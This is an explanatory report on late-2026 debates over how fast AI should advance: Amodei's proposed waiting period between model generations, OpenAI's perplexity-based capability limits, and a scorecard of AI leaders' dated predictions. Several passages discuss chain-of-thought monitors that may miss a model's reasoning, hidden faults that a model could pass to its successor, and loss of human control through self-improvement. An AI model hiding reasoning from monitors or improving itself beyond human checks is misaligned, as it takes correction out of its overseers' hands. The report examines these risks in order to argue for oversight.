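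In January 2026 he had raised a different objection, that if one company or country stopped, others would build the technology anyway. That problem remained in September, and the second and third steps of his plan were meant to solve it.

The replies showed how hard this would be. ANI reported that Altman agreed the industry needed to pace the frontier and matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. A company that judges each model separately can catch a dangerous one before release, but it will not slow the loop if each model passes and the company immediately uses it to develop the next.

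On 14 September Altman named two ways AI could go very badly, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. People could lose control of the future to AI, or a single person or company could gain too much power. Later that month he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, as Constantin notes. On 28 September Pachocki and Clark joined Hinton and Bengio in warning that automated research could set off an intelligence explosion. By then, senior people at both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking governments to help restrain a process their own companies were pursuing.

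### A waiting period between generations

Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, called using AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate over pacing. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a rule for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as one of five principles for a law. The law would require companies to assess the risks of their models, have the models tested and audited, and accept evaluators embedded among their staff. It would also set a speed limit to keep AI from building its successors without people, and it would pace the frontier as a whole.

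Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after it finished training a new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei compared the rule to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. He thought AI could not yet build its successor without people but might be able to soon, and he called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to allow this.

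Anthropic began trying a shorter wait of 14 days on its own models, with safety work exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company might lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic had also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models.

To estimate how much such a wait would slow AI down, suppose a laboratory produces a new model every 90 days and all its research stops during the wait. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days, so the laboratory would advance at 90/104 of its old speed, or about 13% more slowly. A 60-day wait would slow progress by 40%, and a 90-day wait by 50%.

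Those figures are upper bounds because people would keep working during the wait, as would the previous model, whose own waiting period is over. The laboratory would lose only the extra speed the new model would have added. The table adds two invented cases in which research continues with the older model.

| Waiting period | Slowdown if all research stops | Slowdown if the new model would make research 20% faster | Slowdown if the new model would make research twice as fast |
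|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 3% | 7% |
| 60 days | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 90 days | 50% | 14% | 33% |

For example, if the new model makes research 20% faster, it can do in 90 days what would take the older model 108. During a 60-day wait, the older model completes 60 of those 108 days of work. The new model does the remaining 48 in 40 days, so the cycle takes 100 days instead of 90.

The rule therefore slows a laboratory most when each model is much better than the last, and only slightly when each generation improves a little. In a runaway loop, each model would immediately start work on a still better successor. Under the rule, the models that existed at the start of any 60-day period would limit how fast research could go during that period. The rule thus works as a control rod should, although a large enough jump between models could still bring very fast progress once the wait was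 over.

A 60-day wait would probably not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. If AI were two years from a critical level at its current pace, a 10% slowdown would give researchers less than three more months, and a 40% slowdown would give them sixteen. Amodei made pacing the frontier a separate principle, so he may not have expected the waiting period to provide all the time he wanted.

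Amodei's rule may matter more for the time it gives developers to inspect each model than for the slowdown. If a model had a hidden fault, its developer would have at least 60 days to find it before the model could pass it on by writing code or choosing training data for its successor. Altman suggested something similar in 2015, that a person should approve each iteration of self-improving software, but Amodei's rule sets a minimum time. The rule would be of little use if the tests missed the fault or nobody had to act on the results.

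The exemption for safety work could also weaken the rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a software developer, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability. The two are hard to separate. A model that finds a better way to monitor long tasks may also make agents more reliable at them, which would help with capability research. Pachocki noted that advances in alignment had generally been closely tied to advances in AI as a whole. An embedded evaluator could check how a company classified its work, but would need to see most of its research.

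### Limits measured by perplexity

Altman and Brockman published their proposal a few hours after Amodei's, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. They wanted to limit AI's capabilities, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly one generation of AI can contribute to the next.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. It also calls for companies to have to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman had planned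 to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he now thought that solving alignment might not be enough.

To measure capability, they favoured perplexity together with other tests. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Its score depends on the probability, p, that it gave to the token that did come next. For a text of n tokens:

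log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one half and then one eighth, its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as for a choice between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Pachocki had argued for this measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he also published the scores of the company's models. The second column of figures below converts his scores to perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

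| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, which he did not name | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Small changes in perplexity have accompanied large changes in ability, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki treated this as a reason to watch perplexity, because ordinary tests can only detect abilities that someone has thought of, while a steady fall in perplexity would be a sign that new ones were likely. He proposed that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

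Perplexity is a sensible choice for a limit related to monitoring. Better pretraining lowers perplexity, and Pachocki had written in September that better pretraining also made models smarter even when they wrote out no reasoning for a monitor to read. Falling perplexity is therefore some evidence that chain-of-thought monitors are missing more of the models' reasoning.

But the score leaves out much of what makes AI capable. Pachocki acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's ability without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that time the company turned chatbots into reasoning models and agents. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of that progress, so regulation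 would have to rely heavily on the other tests.

Comparing companies is harder still, because a model's score depends on the text used for the test, and OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code. InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot verify the results. If OpenAI shared the code so that rivals could test their models on it, the rivals could also train on it, which would make the test worthless. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Microsoft's AI chief doubted that different laboratories' scores could be compared directly, and that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score did not prove a model was accurate.

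Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because nobody knows how much of any text is unpredictable. Suppose a model improves from 0.76 to 0.68. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, the model would have removed half of its avoidable error. If the lowest were 0.30, the model would have removed about a sixth. Pachocki expected that as models approached the minimum, smaller improvements in score would mean larger leaps in intelligence, so evenly spaced thresholds would allow larger and larger leaps.

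Even so, some outsiders welcomed the disclosure. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently. A company under a limit on computing power could still improve its models with better algorithms, and perplexity would reflect those improvements if they made pretraining better.

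Pachocki also made a forecast about takeoff speed in his post. He thought that by focusing on full automation, people usually missed an earlier danger, that AI might suddenly become very good at one part of AI research, designing better pretraining methods. OpenAI had seen something similar in mathematics, where its model began to solve long-standing problems one after another once its score reached about 0.76. He thought a similar burst of progress in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring would probably advance too slowly to make it safe to let that progress run at full speed.

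One weakness of the comparison is that a mathematician can check a proof by reading it, while a new training method has to be tested in experiments that use scarce chips. He partly acknowledged this, but answered that researchers in his field had often missed simple insights for years. That makes a burst of good ideas plausible, but does not show how quickly a laboratory could test them. The avalanche was also still a prediction, since in a footnote he attributed the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part of it to AI.

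Constantin observes that Altman and Brockman did not say in their 30 November proposal where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that did not. They wrote that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model, but did not define a passing result. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) had raised much the same problem with Pachocki's version a week earlier. Neither text gives a perplexity score that corresponds to human intelligence, so it is not clear how the measure would show how smart AI had become "relative to people".

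Thresholds would also affect a takeoff differently than a waiting period would. Companies could race to the first threshold as fast as they liked, then stop until their safeguards were ready. If they kept buying chips during the stop, they would build up the compute overhang that Altman warned about in 2023, and might reach the next threshold very quickly once they resumed. Closely spaced thresholds would limit the size of each leap. Adding a waiting period would also slow the approach to each threshold.

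### The regulator, the rivals and a full stop

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. Le Pogam also feared that the largest laboratories, which can afford many lawyers, would write the rules and keep newcomers out.

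His first complaint is too strong if it covers all of Amodei's writing. In June Amodei had wanted to limit the government's power to four named risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But a power to extend a waiting period would be more valuable than most regulatory powers, since a company could lose its lead in a few extra months. A rule that applies only to frontier models would not necessarily protect the leaders either, because it would slow them and leave smaller companies free to catch up, at least until those companies reached the frontier too.

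A more serious drawback is that rivals outside the law could catch up. Amodei described US frontier laboratories as rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 60-day wait slowed US laboratories by 40% and Chinese ones kept advancing at the old US pace, a six-month lead would disappear in 15 months and a twelve-month lead in 30. With a 10% slowdown, those leads would last five and ten years. A waiting period mild enough to preserve the lead would therefore leave most of the acceleration in place. The calculation may exaggerate China's gains, because trailing laboratories often copy the leader and slow down when it does. Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its export controls on chips, which would slow Chinese laboratories directly.

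Other critics think Amodei asked for too little. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported all three principles on risk reports, testing and evaluators, but doubted they would have much effect. He thought xAI or Meta could easily produce a risk report that technically complied with the law. To protect their trade secrets, he wrote, laboratories had not given embedded evaluators the full access they had promised. He also asked why Amodei believed that Anthropic could build superintelligence safely, or would notice in time if it could not.

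Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The first reason applies to a pause by the United States alone. If China and every other developer verifiably stopped too, only the other two reasons would remain.

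Mowshowitz therefore asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If so, his main disagreement with people who want a full stop is over whether governments can negotiate and enforce one. If not, he thinks the benefits of continuing are worth the risk even when nobody is racing him.

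## How the dated predictions have held up

Amodei and Altman now want legislators to act on what they expect AI to do in 2027. AI company leaders have made dated predictions for years, and by December 2026 enough of those dates had passed to check how reliable such predictions are.

### Fourteen predictions

The table selects predictions by a rule, because a score means little if the scorer picks them by hand. The predictions come from *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection by jessicata on the forum LessWrong, and from the essays, emails and interviews already discussed. The table includes a prediction if OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI or xAI, or a founder or head of one of them, said what AI would do, and the earliest date they gave had arrived by the start of December 2026. It leaves out forecasts about jobs and growth, warnings of danger, and forecasts given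 as numerical odds. A forecast that someone repeated counts once.

Outsiders have assessed few of these predictions. jessicata graded two, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined one of those more closely. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel told Amodei that his 2023 forecast had been right. For the other predictions, the last column gives the best evidence available.

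| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Judge or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, July 2017 | AI will have "completely solved" robotics, proved a long-standing theorem and begun to win programming contests consistently | July 2020 | Miss | Robotics is still unsolved |
| Altman, March 2021 | Programs that can think will read legal documents and give medical advice | March 2026 | Hit | Chatbots do both |
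| Amodei, August 2023 | In an hour's conversation, AI might pass for a generally well-educated person | August 2026 | Hit | Patel |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Miss | jessicata ("mostly false") |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta and others will probably have an AI that works as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Probable miss | Zuckerberg's later disappointment with agents |
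| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of the code | September 2025 | Miss | jessicata; Redwood Research |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all of the code | March 2026 | Miss | Anthropic's figure for May 2026 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open | Not met so far |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI will write most of the code for Meta's work on coding agents | October 2026 | Probable hit | Amodei, on major AI companies in general |
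| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring systems that can find novel insights | End of 2026 | Hit | Mathematicians who checked AI proofs |
| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence by next year "for sure" | End of 2026 | Open | Musk says it has arrived |
| Suleyman, 2025 | AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | Open, probably a miss | People still often step in during tasks of a few hours |
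| Altman, October 2025 | A research assistant at the level of an intern | September 2026 | Partial hit | OpenAI itself |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Models might do everything software engineers do | January 2027 | Open | Not met so far |

Nine of the fourteen predictions have come due, and a tenth, Altman's forecast of novel insights, came true before its deadline. Four of these ten were hits or probable hits, one was a partial hit, and five were misses or probable misses. Counting the partial hit as half gives a score of 45%. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, scored 57% by the same method on 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025. The ten forecasts here are too few for that difference to mean much.

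The direction of the errors is more informative, because all five misses came from expecting AI too soon. jessicata found the same tendency in her longer list but warned of a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to expect fast progress. Hassabis and Legg do not appear in the table because their dates for AGI begin in 2028.

Zuckerberg's prediction about AI engineers is the least certain of the misses. Wccftech's *Mark Zuckerberg Predicts AI Might Replace Mid-Level Engineers In 2025* quotes it from Joe Rogan's podcast. Weeks later, he told investors that such an AI would be "a profound milestone", according to Fortune (2025). A year later, Meta reported that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, according to Calfkicker's *Meta’s Zuckerberg*, a weak source that gets the finance chief's name wrong. An AI that could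 replace a mid-level engineer should eventually raise output by much more than that, although Zuckerberg had said it would be expensive to run at first.

His second forecast probably came true. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, but he gave no figure for Meta.

Altman's forecast of novel insights was too modest. That November OpenAI expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026, but a year later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that two independent groups said the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified it on his own computer.

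A computer can check that each step of such a proof follows from the last, but people must still check that the code states the right problem, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not consider a prize until at least two years after publication. Altman's forecast doesn't depend on this one proof, though. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* describes several other proofs, including one from Anthropic that settles a question about how hard certain algebraic calculations are.

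The rule excludes the other two milestones in "The Gentle Singularity". Altman wrote in June 2025 that the year "has seen" the arrival of agents, which described the present. He also wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. That claim would not be false if no such robots appeared, though it would look like a poor forecast.

It also excludes Superalignment, OpenAI's July 2023 plan to solve the core problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. The July 2027 deadline has not passed, but OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left, and in September 2026 Pachocki still did not consider alignment adequately solved.

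### Ninety percent of which code?

Amodei made his best-known forecast on 10 March 2025, when he said that "in three to six months" AI would be writing 90% of the code, and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was answering a question about jobs and did not limit the claim to his own company.

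When the six months were up, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded that the forecast had not come true. The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude's answer began with a grade of F. In October, however, Amodei told Salesforce head Marc Benioff that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies Anthropic worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", though not uniformly.

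Redwood Research tested the claim on the reading most favourable to Amodei, that he had meant Anthropic alone. From Amodei's remarks and private conversations with staff, Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared programs. A minority of teams had reached 90%. With small single-use scripts included, the company's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. So the forecast was false for the world and for Anthropic's merged code, true for some teams, and perhaps true for Anthropic's code as a whole if those scripts are counted. In May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic put the AI-written share of its merged code at over 80%, still short of "essentially all".

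A commenter on jessicata's list argued that lines of code were a natural reading of "90 percent of the code", even if they measure productivity badly. That reading is fair to Amodei, but it makes his forecast less important. In early 2026 he told Patel that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion" and that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He also estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work as a whole by 15–20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier, which was about when his forecast came due. So even if he had been entirely right about the code, his own estimate implies that AI would barely have changed the pace of progress by then.

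### A goal that OpenAI marked itself

OpenAI says it succeeded in building an AI research "intern", but no one else has judged whether it did. Altman had named the month in which to expect the intern, but not what it would have to do to qualify. When the month came, OpenAI defined "intern", measured its own system and concluded that it had met the goal.

Nobody has shown that the announcement is false, but a test that the company writes after seeing the results gives little evidence of its skill at forecasting. If Altman had said in October 2025 that an agent would finish, say, 80% of three-day research tasks without help, outsiders could have asked for the success rate. The measurements OpenAI published suggest that the agents would have failed that test, because people often stepped in on much shorter tasks. Half credit seems right for software that does useful research but needs people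 to step in that often. OpenAI can avoid the same dispute over its automated researcher, due in March 2028, by publishing a test beforehand.

### How much one miss proves

In the same March 2025 talk, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. Even if 75% is the right probability, the forecast has a one in four chance of failing, so a failure in 2029 would be some evidence against his estimate but would not disprove it.

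How much a missed forecast should count against a forecaster depends on how much more often an unreliable one would miss. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be careful or a booster. When the forecaster gives an event a 75% chance, it happens 75% of the time if the forecaster is careful and 25% of the time if the forecaster is a booster. A miss is three times as likely from a booster, so after one miss the reader should put the chance that the forecaster is careful at 25%. A second miss lowers it to 10%, while a correct second forecast returns it to 50%. These figures assume that the forecasts are independent, but Amodei's two forecasts about code are nearly the same forecast.

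A Redwood Research post scored the 90% forecast in this way. It took "three to six months" to mean a chance of about 65% within six months, and estimated that its author would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. Each bit doubles one forecaster's credibility relative to the other's. Someone who had given the forecast a 25% chance would have beaten Amodei by about that much, because they would have put the chance of failure at 0.75 against his 0.35, a ratio of about 2.1. One such result is a modest reason to trust Amodei less.

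This defence is not available to everyone. Musk said "for sure", and a single miss does refute a claim of certainty.

Mowshowitz made the same point in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic led many people to bring their forecasts forward to 2027. He wrote that if 2027 passes without the events they forecast, they should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others gave him almost none. Mowshowitz added that even when a forecaster is well calibrated, events will usually come later than the earliest median date that forecaster has ever given. Critics who quote only a forecaster's earliest date will therefore overstate how often the forecaster was wrong.

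### Forecasts that were too slow

Sceptics give fewer dates, so they have fewer chances to be proved wrong. LeCun's clearest miss came in January 2022, when he told Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

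The Riemann proof also surprised people with no stake in the argument. Some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and a month before the announcement the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times. jessicata also marked one of her own forecasts wrong, writing that she had underestimated how much reasoning models would improve. In 2023 she had expected models to keep failing at something close to a particular word puzzle that people find easy.

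Marcus's prediction held up better. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of that year no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he had set with Miles Brundage, and jessicata graded this correct. He gave a number, a deadline and a list of tasks in advance, and none of the company leaders in the table gave all three.

### Words that changed their meaning

Musk predicted that digital superintelligence, which he defined in 2025 as AI "smarter than any human at anything", would arrive by the end of 2026. On 31 August 2026 he posted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, which implied that it would miss his earlier deadline. Then on 22 November, after the Riemann announcement, he declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* noted that he named no model and gave no evidence in the post. His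 forecast has come true only under a looser definition than the one he gave in 2025, because a proof in mathematics does not show that AI is better than people at everything else.

LeCun replied that the world had superintelligence but still no car that could drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This standard is consistent with his long-held view that AI must understand the physical world. But driving tests a different ability from the text-only knowledge he called impossible in 2022, and a sceptic can avoid admitting a failed prediction by switching to another unsolved task.

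The word "singularity" has become even looser. Altman used it for a stretch of a long exponential with no distinct moment when it took off. In October 2026 Jack Clark said "the singularity is here", meaning that AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better technology, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. Musk used the word for the arrival of superintelligence, so someone could agree with Clark and still think Musk was badly wrong.

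The meaning of "takeoff" changed similarly. In 2023 Altman used it for the period after the first AGI, but by June 2025 he was applying it to a time before AGI. A 2023 forecast that takeoff would begin by mid-2025 would be right under the newer meaning but wrong under the older one. Amodei told Patel that he expected a "soft takeoff", by which he meant smooth progress, though he called the curve "relatively steep".

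In 2025 the researcher who goes by Davidad made a guess about recursive self-improvement (RSI), that "the RSI loop on algorithms will probably be closed" by December 2026. Whether he was right depends on how much of the work people can still do in a closed loop. METR's findings at Anthropic support him if AI only has to cause most of a laboratory's acceleration. If AI has to do the work without people, he was wrong, since Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI probably could not yet build its successor alone.

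In January 2025, Hassabis said that AGI should be able to invent its own conjectures as well as prove existing ones, for instance to "come up with a new Riemann hypothesis". When AI helped to prove the existing Riemann hypothesis 22 months later, the result did not meet his test. Because he had set the test beforehand, he could not be accused of raising the bar in response.

### Who changed the forecast and who changed the word

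Musk's predictions have been the least consistent. He first forecast AGI by 2029, according to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*, then by the end of 2025, then 2026, then 2027, before announcing that superintelligence was already here. In April 2024 he expected AI to exceed all human intelligence combined in five years. In 2026 he told The Economist that this might take "around five years", as IBTimes UK reported in *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'*, so his predicted date had slipped by about two years. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complains that Musk moves the dates quietly. Marcus is a committed opponent who has twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet, but the dates are on record, and Musk gave no reason in the August post for the delay.

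Altman changes his forecasts and sometimes admits it. He said in early 2025 that he had come to find a fast takeoff more plausible, and in 2026 that he was "delighted" to have been wrong about how soon entry-level office jobs would disappear, according to Fortune (2026). He is less reliable when describing his past views. In September 2026 he said that a year earlier he had not believed the world was on a short path to superintelligence, but in June 2025 he had written that "humanity is close to building digital superintelligence". The two statements could be consistent if "close" meant five years and "short" means one or two, but he has rarely explained his forecasts in enough detail to tell.

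Amodei's underlying view has been the steadiest of the three, and he has expected smooth, steep progress since at least 2023. His dates for powerful AI have slipped, though by less than Musk's. In March 2025 Anthropic expected it in late 2026 or early 2027, while Amodei himself said that month that it was two to four years away. In early 2026 he said he had a hunch, with even odds, that it would arrive in one to three years, and he put the chance within ten years at 90%. In June 2026 he wrote that it was likely if AI's scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which points to mid-2027 to mid-2028. He did not mention Anthropic's earlier window in that passage. Redwood Research had worried in 2025 that Anthropic would be slow to admit a miss on that forecast, and Anthropic has until early 2027 to prove that worry wrong. Amodei explained one large change much more fully. He had opposed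 a pause in 2023, and in a September 2026 essay he gave his reasons for wanting to slow down.

Zuckerberg lowered his expectations after agents disappointed him, but his company soon sounded confident again. On 22 November 2026, four months after Zuckerberg told staff about the agents' slow progress, Meta's Alexandr Wang published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving", according to Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026).

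Sutskever gave the clearest reason for changing a date. He pushed his forecast back because models still generalise much worse than people do, an explanation researchers can test. Legg has put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50% since 2011. His unchanged forecast shows either foresight or a failure to learn from fifteen years of evidence. Whether AGI arrives by 2028 will not settle which, because he gave both outcomes equal odds.

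## Whether commercial motives explain the statements

The people who make these forecasts run companies that need investors, staff and government goodwill. Anthropic alone raised more than $107 billion around its listing in November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Amodei and his six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Many critics think this money explains what the leaders say about takeoff speed, but nearly any message about speed can help an AI company. Talk of fast progress attracts investors, talk of fast and dangerous progress may bring rules that hurt rivals, and talk of gentle change may keep rules away. Finding a motive for a statement is therefore much easier than showing that the speaker would have said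 something else without it.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Raising capital | Claims get bolder before share sales and in front of investors, who hear little about danger |
| Winning rules that burden rivals | Leaders stress danger to legislators and propose rules that their own company already meets |
| Calming the public to avoid rules | Leaders tell the public and legislators that life will go on, and oppose binding limits |
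| Recruiting | Leaders say what researchers want to hear, and change it when researchers change their minds |
| Sincere belief | Leaders say much the same to everyone, said it before they had a stake, and accept losses because of it |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A leader may believe a forecast and still publish it when it will most help the company. Leaders may also sincerely believe that AI will improve fast without being very worried about it, so evidence about their expectations may not be evidence about their worries, or the reverse.

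### What investors hear

In its S-1, Anthropic presented self-improvement as both a plan and a danger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop" as Anthropic's core business plan, since the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also warned that AI's contribution to its research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

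A company that only wanted to excite investors would presumably say less about danger. Anthropic's IPO filing has 93 pages on risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. But the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in such filings. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's filing played down the danger compared with what Amodei tells the public, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

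Anthropic's IPO filing and Amodei's statements differ most sharply on pace. In a draft of the filing that Reuters saw in late September, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). About two weeks earlier, Amodei had asked the industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic will slow down only when its rivals do, which is how Mowshowitz understands the final S-1.

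OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare. It filed confidentially to go public in June, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In October, OpenAI told private investors that growth had sped up since it launched GPT-6 Astra, and that annualised revenue would rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) attributes this to a single source. Nobody has reported that OpenAI also promised investors a fast takeoff.

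### What everyone else hears

In May 2023, a US senator quoted a sentence Altman wrote in 2015 describing superhuman machine intelligence as the greatest threat to humanity, and suggested that he might have meant the threat to jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. His response is consistent with trying to calm legislators, but at the same hearing he asked for an agency to license the most powerful models, which a company trying to avoid rules would be unlikely to do. In July, Amodei told the Senate that the scaling of open models, which anyone can download, was going down "a very dangerous path", as Tech Trenches notes. Open models compete with the ones Anthropic sells, so his warning is consistent with trying to burden rivals, but safeguards are also easier to remove from open models.

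Both men asked the UN Security Council for restraint in September 2026. Company leaders sometimes give their staff a more sober account than they give the public. Zuckerberg, for example, told Meta's employees that he was disappointed with agents. Google made its boldest statements in a video about its new model and its most cautious ones in its safety report.

Some critics outside OpenAI suspected that its 2023 post on AGI expressed its safety team's views more than Altman's, and worried that the team's members had since lost influence. Altman's 2015 posts are evidence against a strong version of this suspicion, because he wrote about the danger of AI before he had a safety team.

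Most of these differences are in emphasis. A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress is more troubling because it would have had legal force. The bill leaked in October 2026, according to Tech Trenches, citing Politico. Under it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model threatened, in the immediate future, to do over $1 billion of damage or to kill or badly hurt over 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Within days an Anthropic policy lead promised to change that provision, and in late November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law. He had taken a similar position in June 2025, when he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. His main objection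 then was that Congress had no federal plan to replace those laws, and the draft bill would have supplied one. Even so, his public essay in November was much stricter than the bill Anthropic had privately offered to legislators.

### Launches, filings and essays

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing around the time of launches and share sales. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft S-1 on 1 June, and Clark co-wrote "When AI builds itself" three days later. Amodei's essay on AI policy came nine days after the filing. His first essay on pacing came ten days before the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, and his second came eleven days after the listing.

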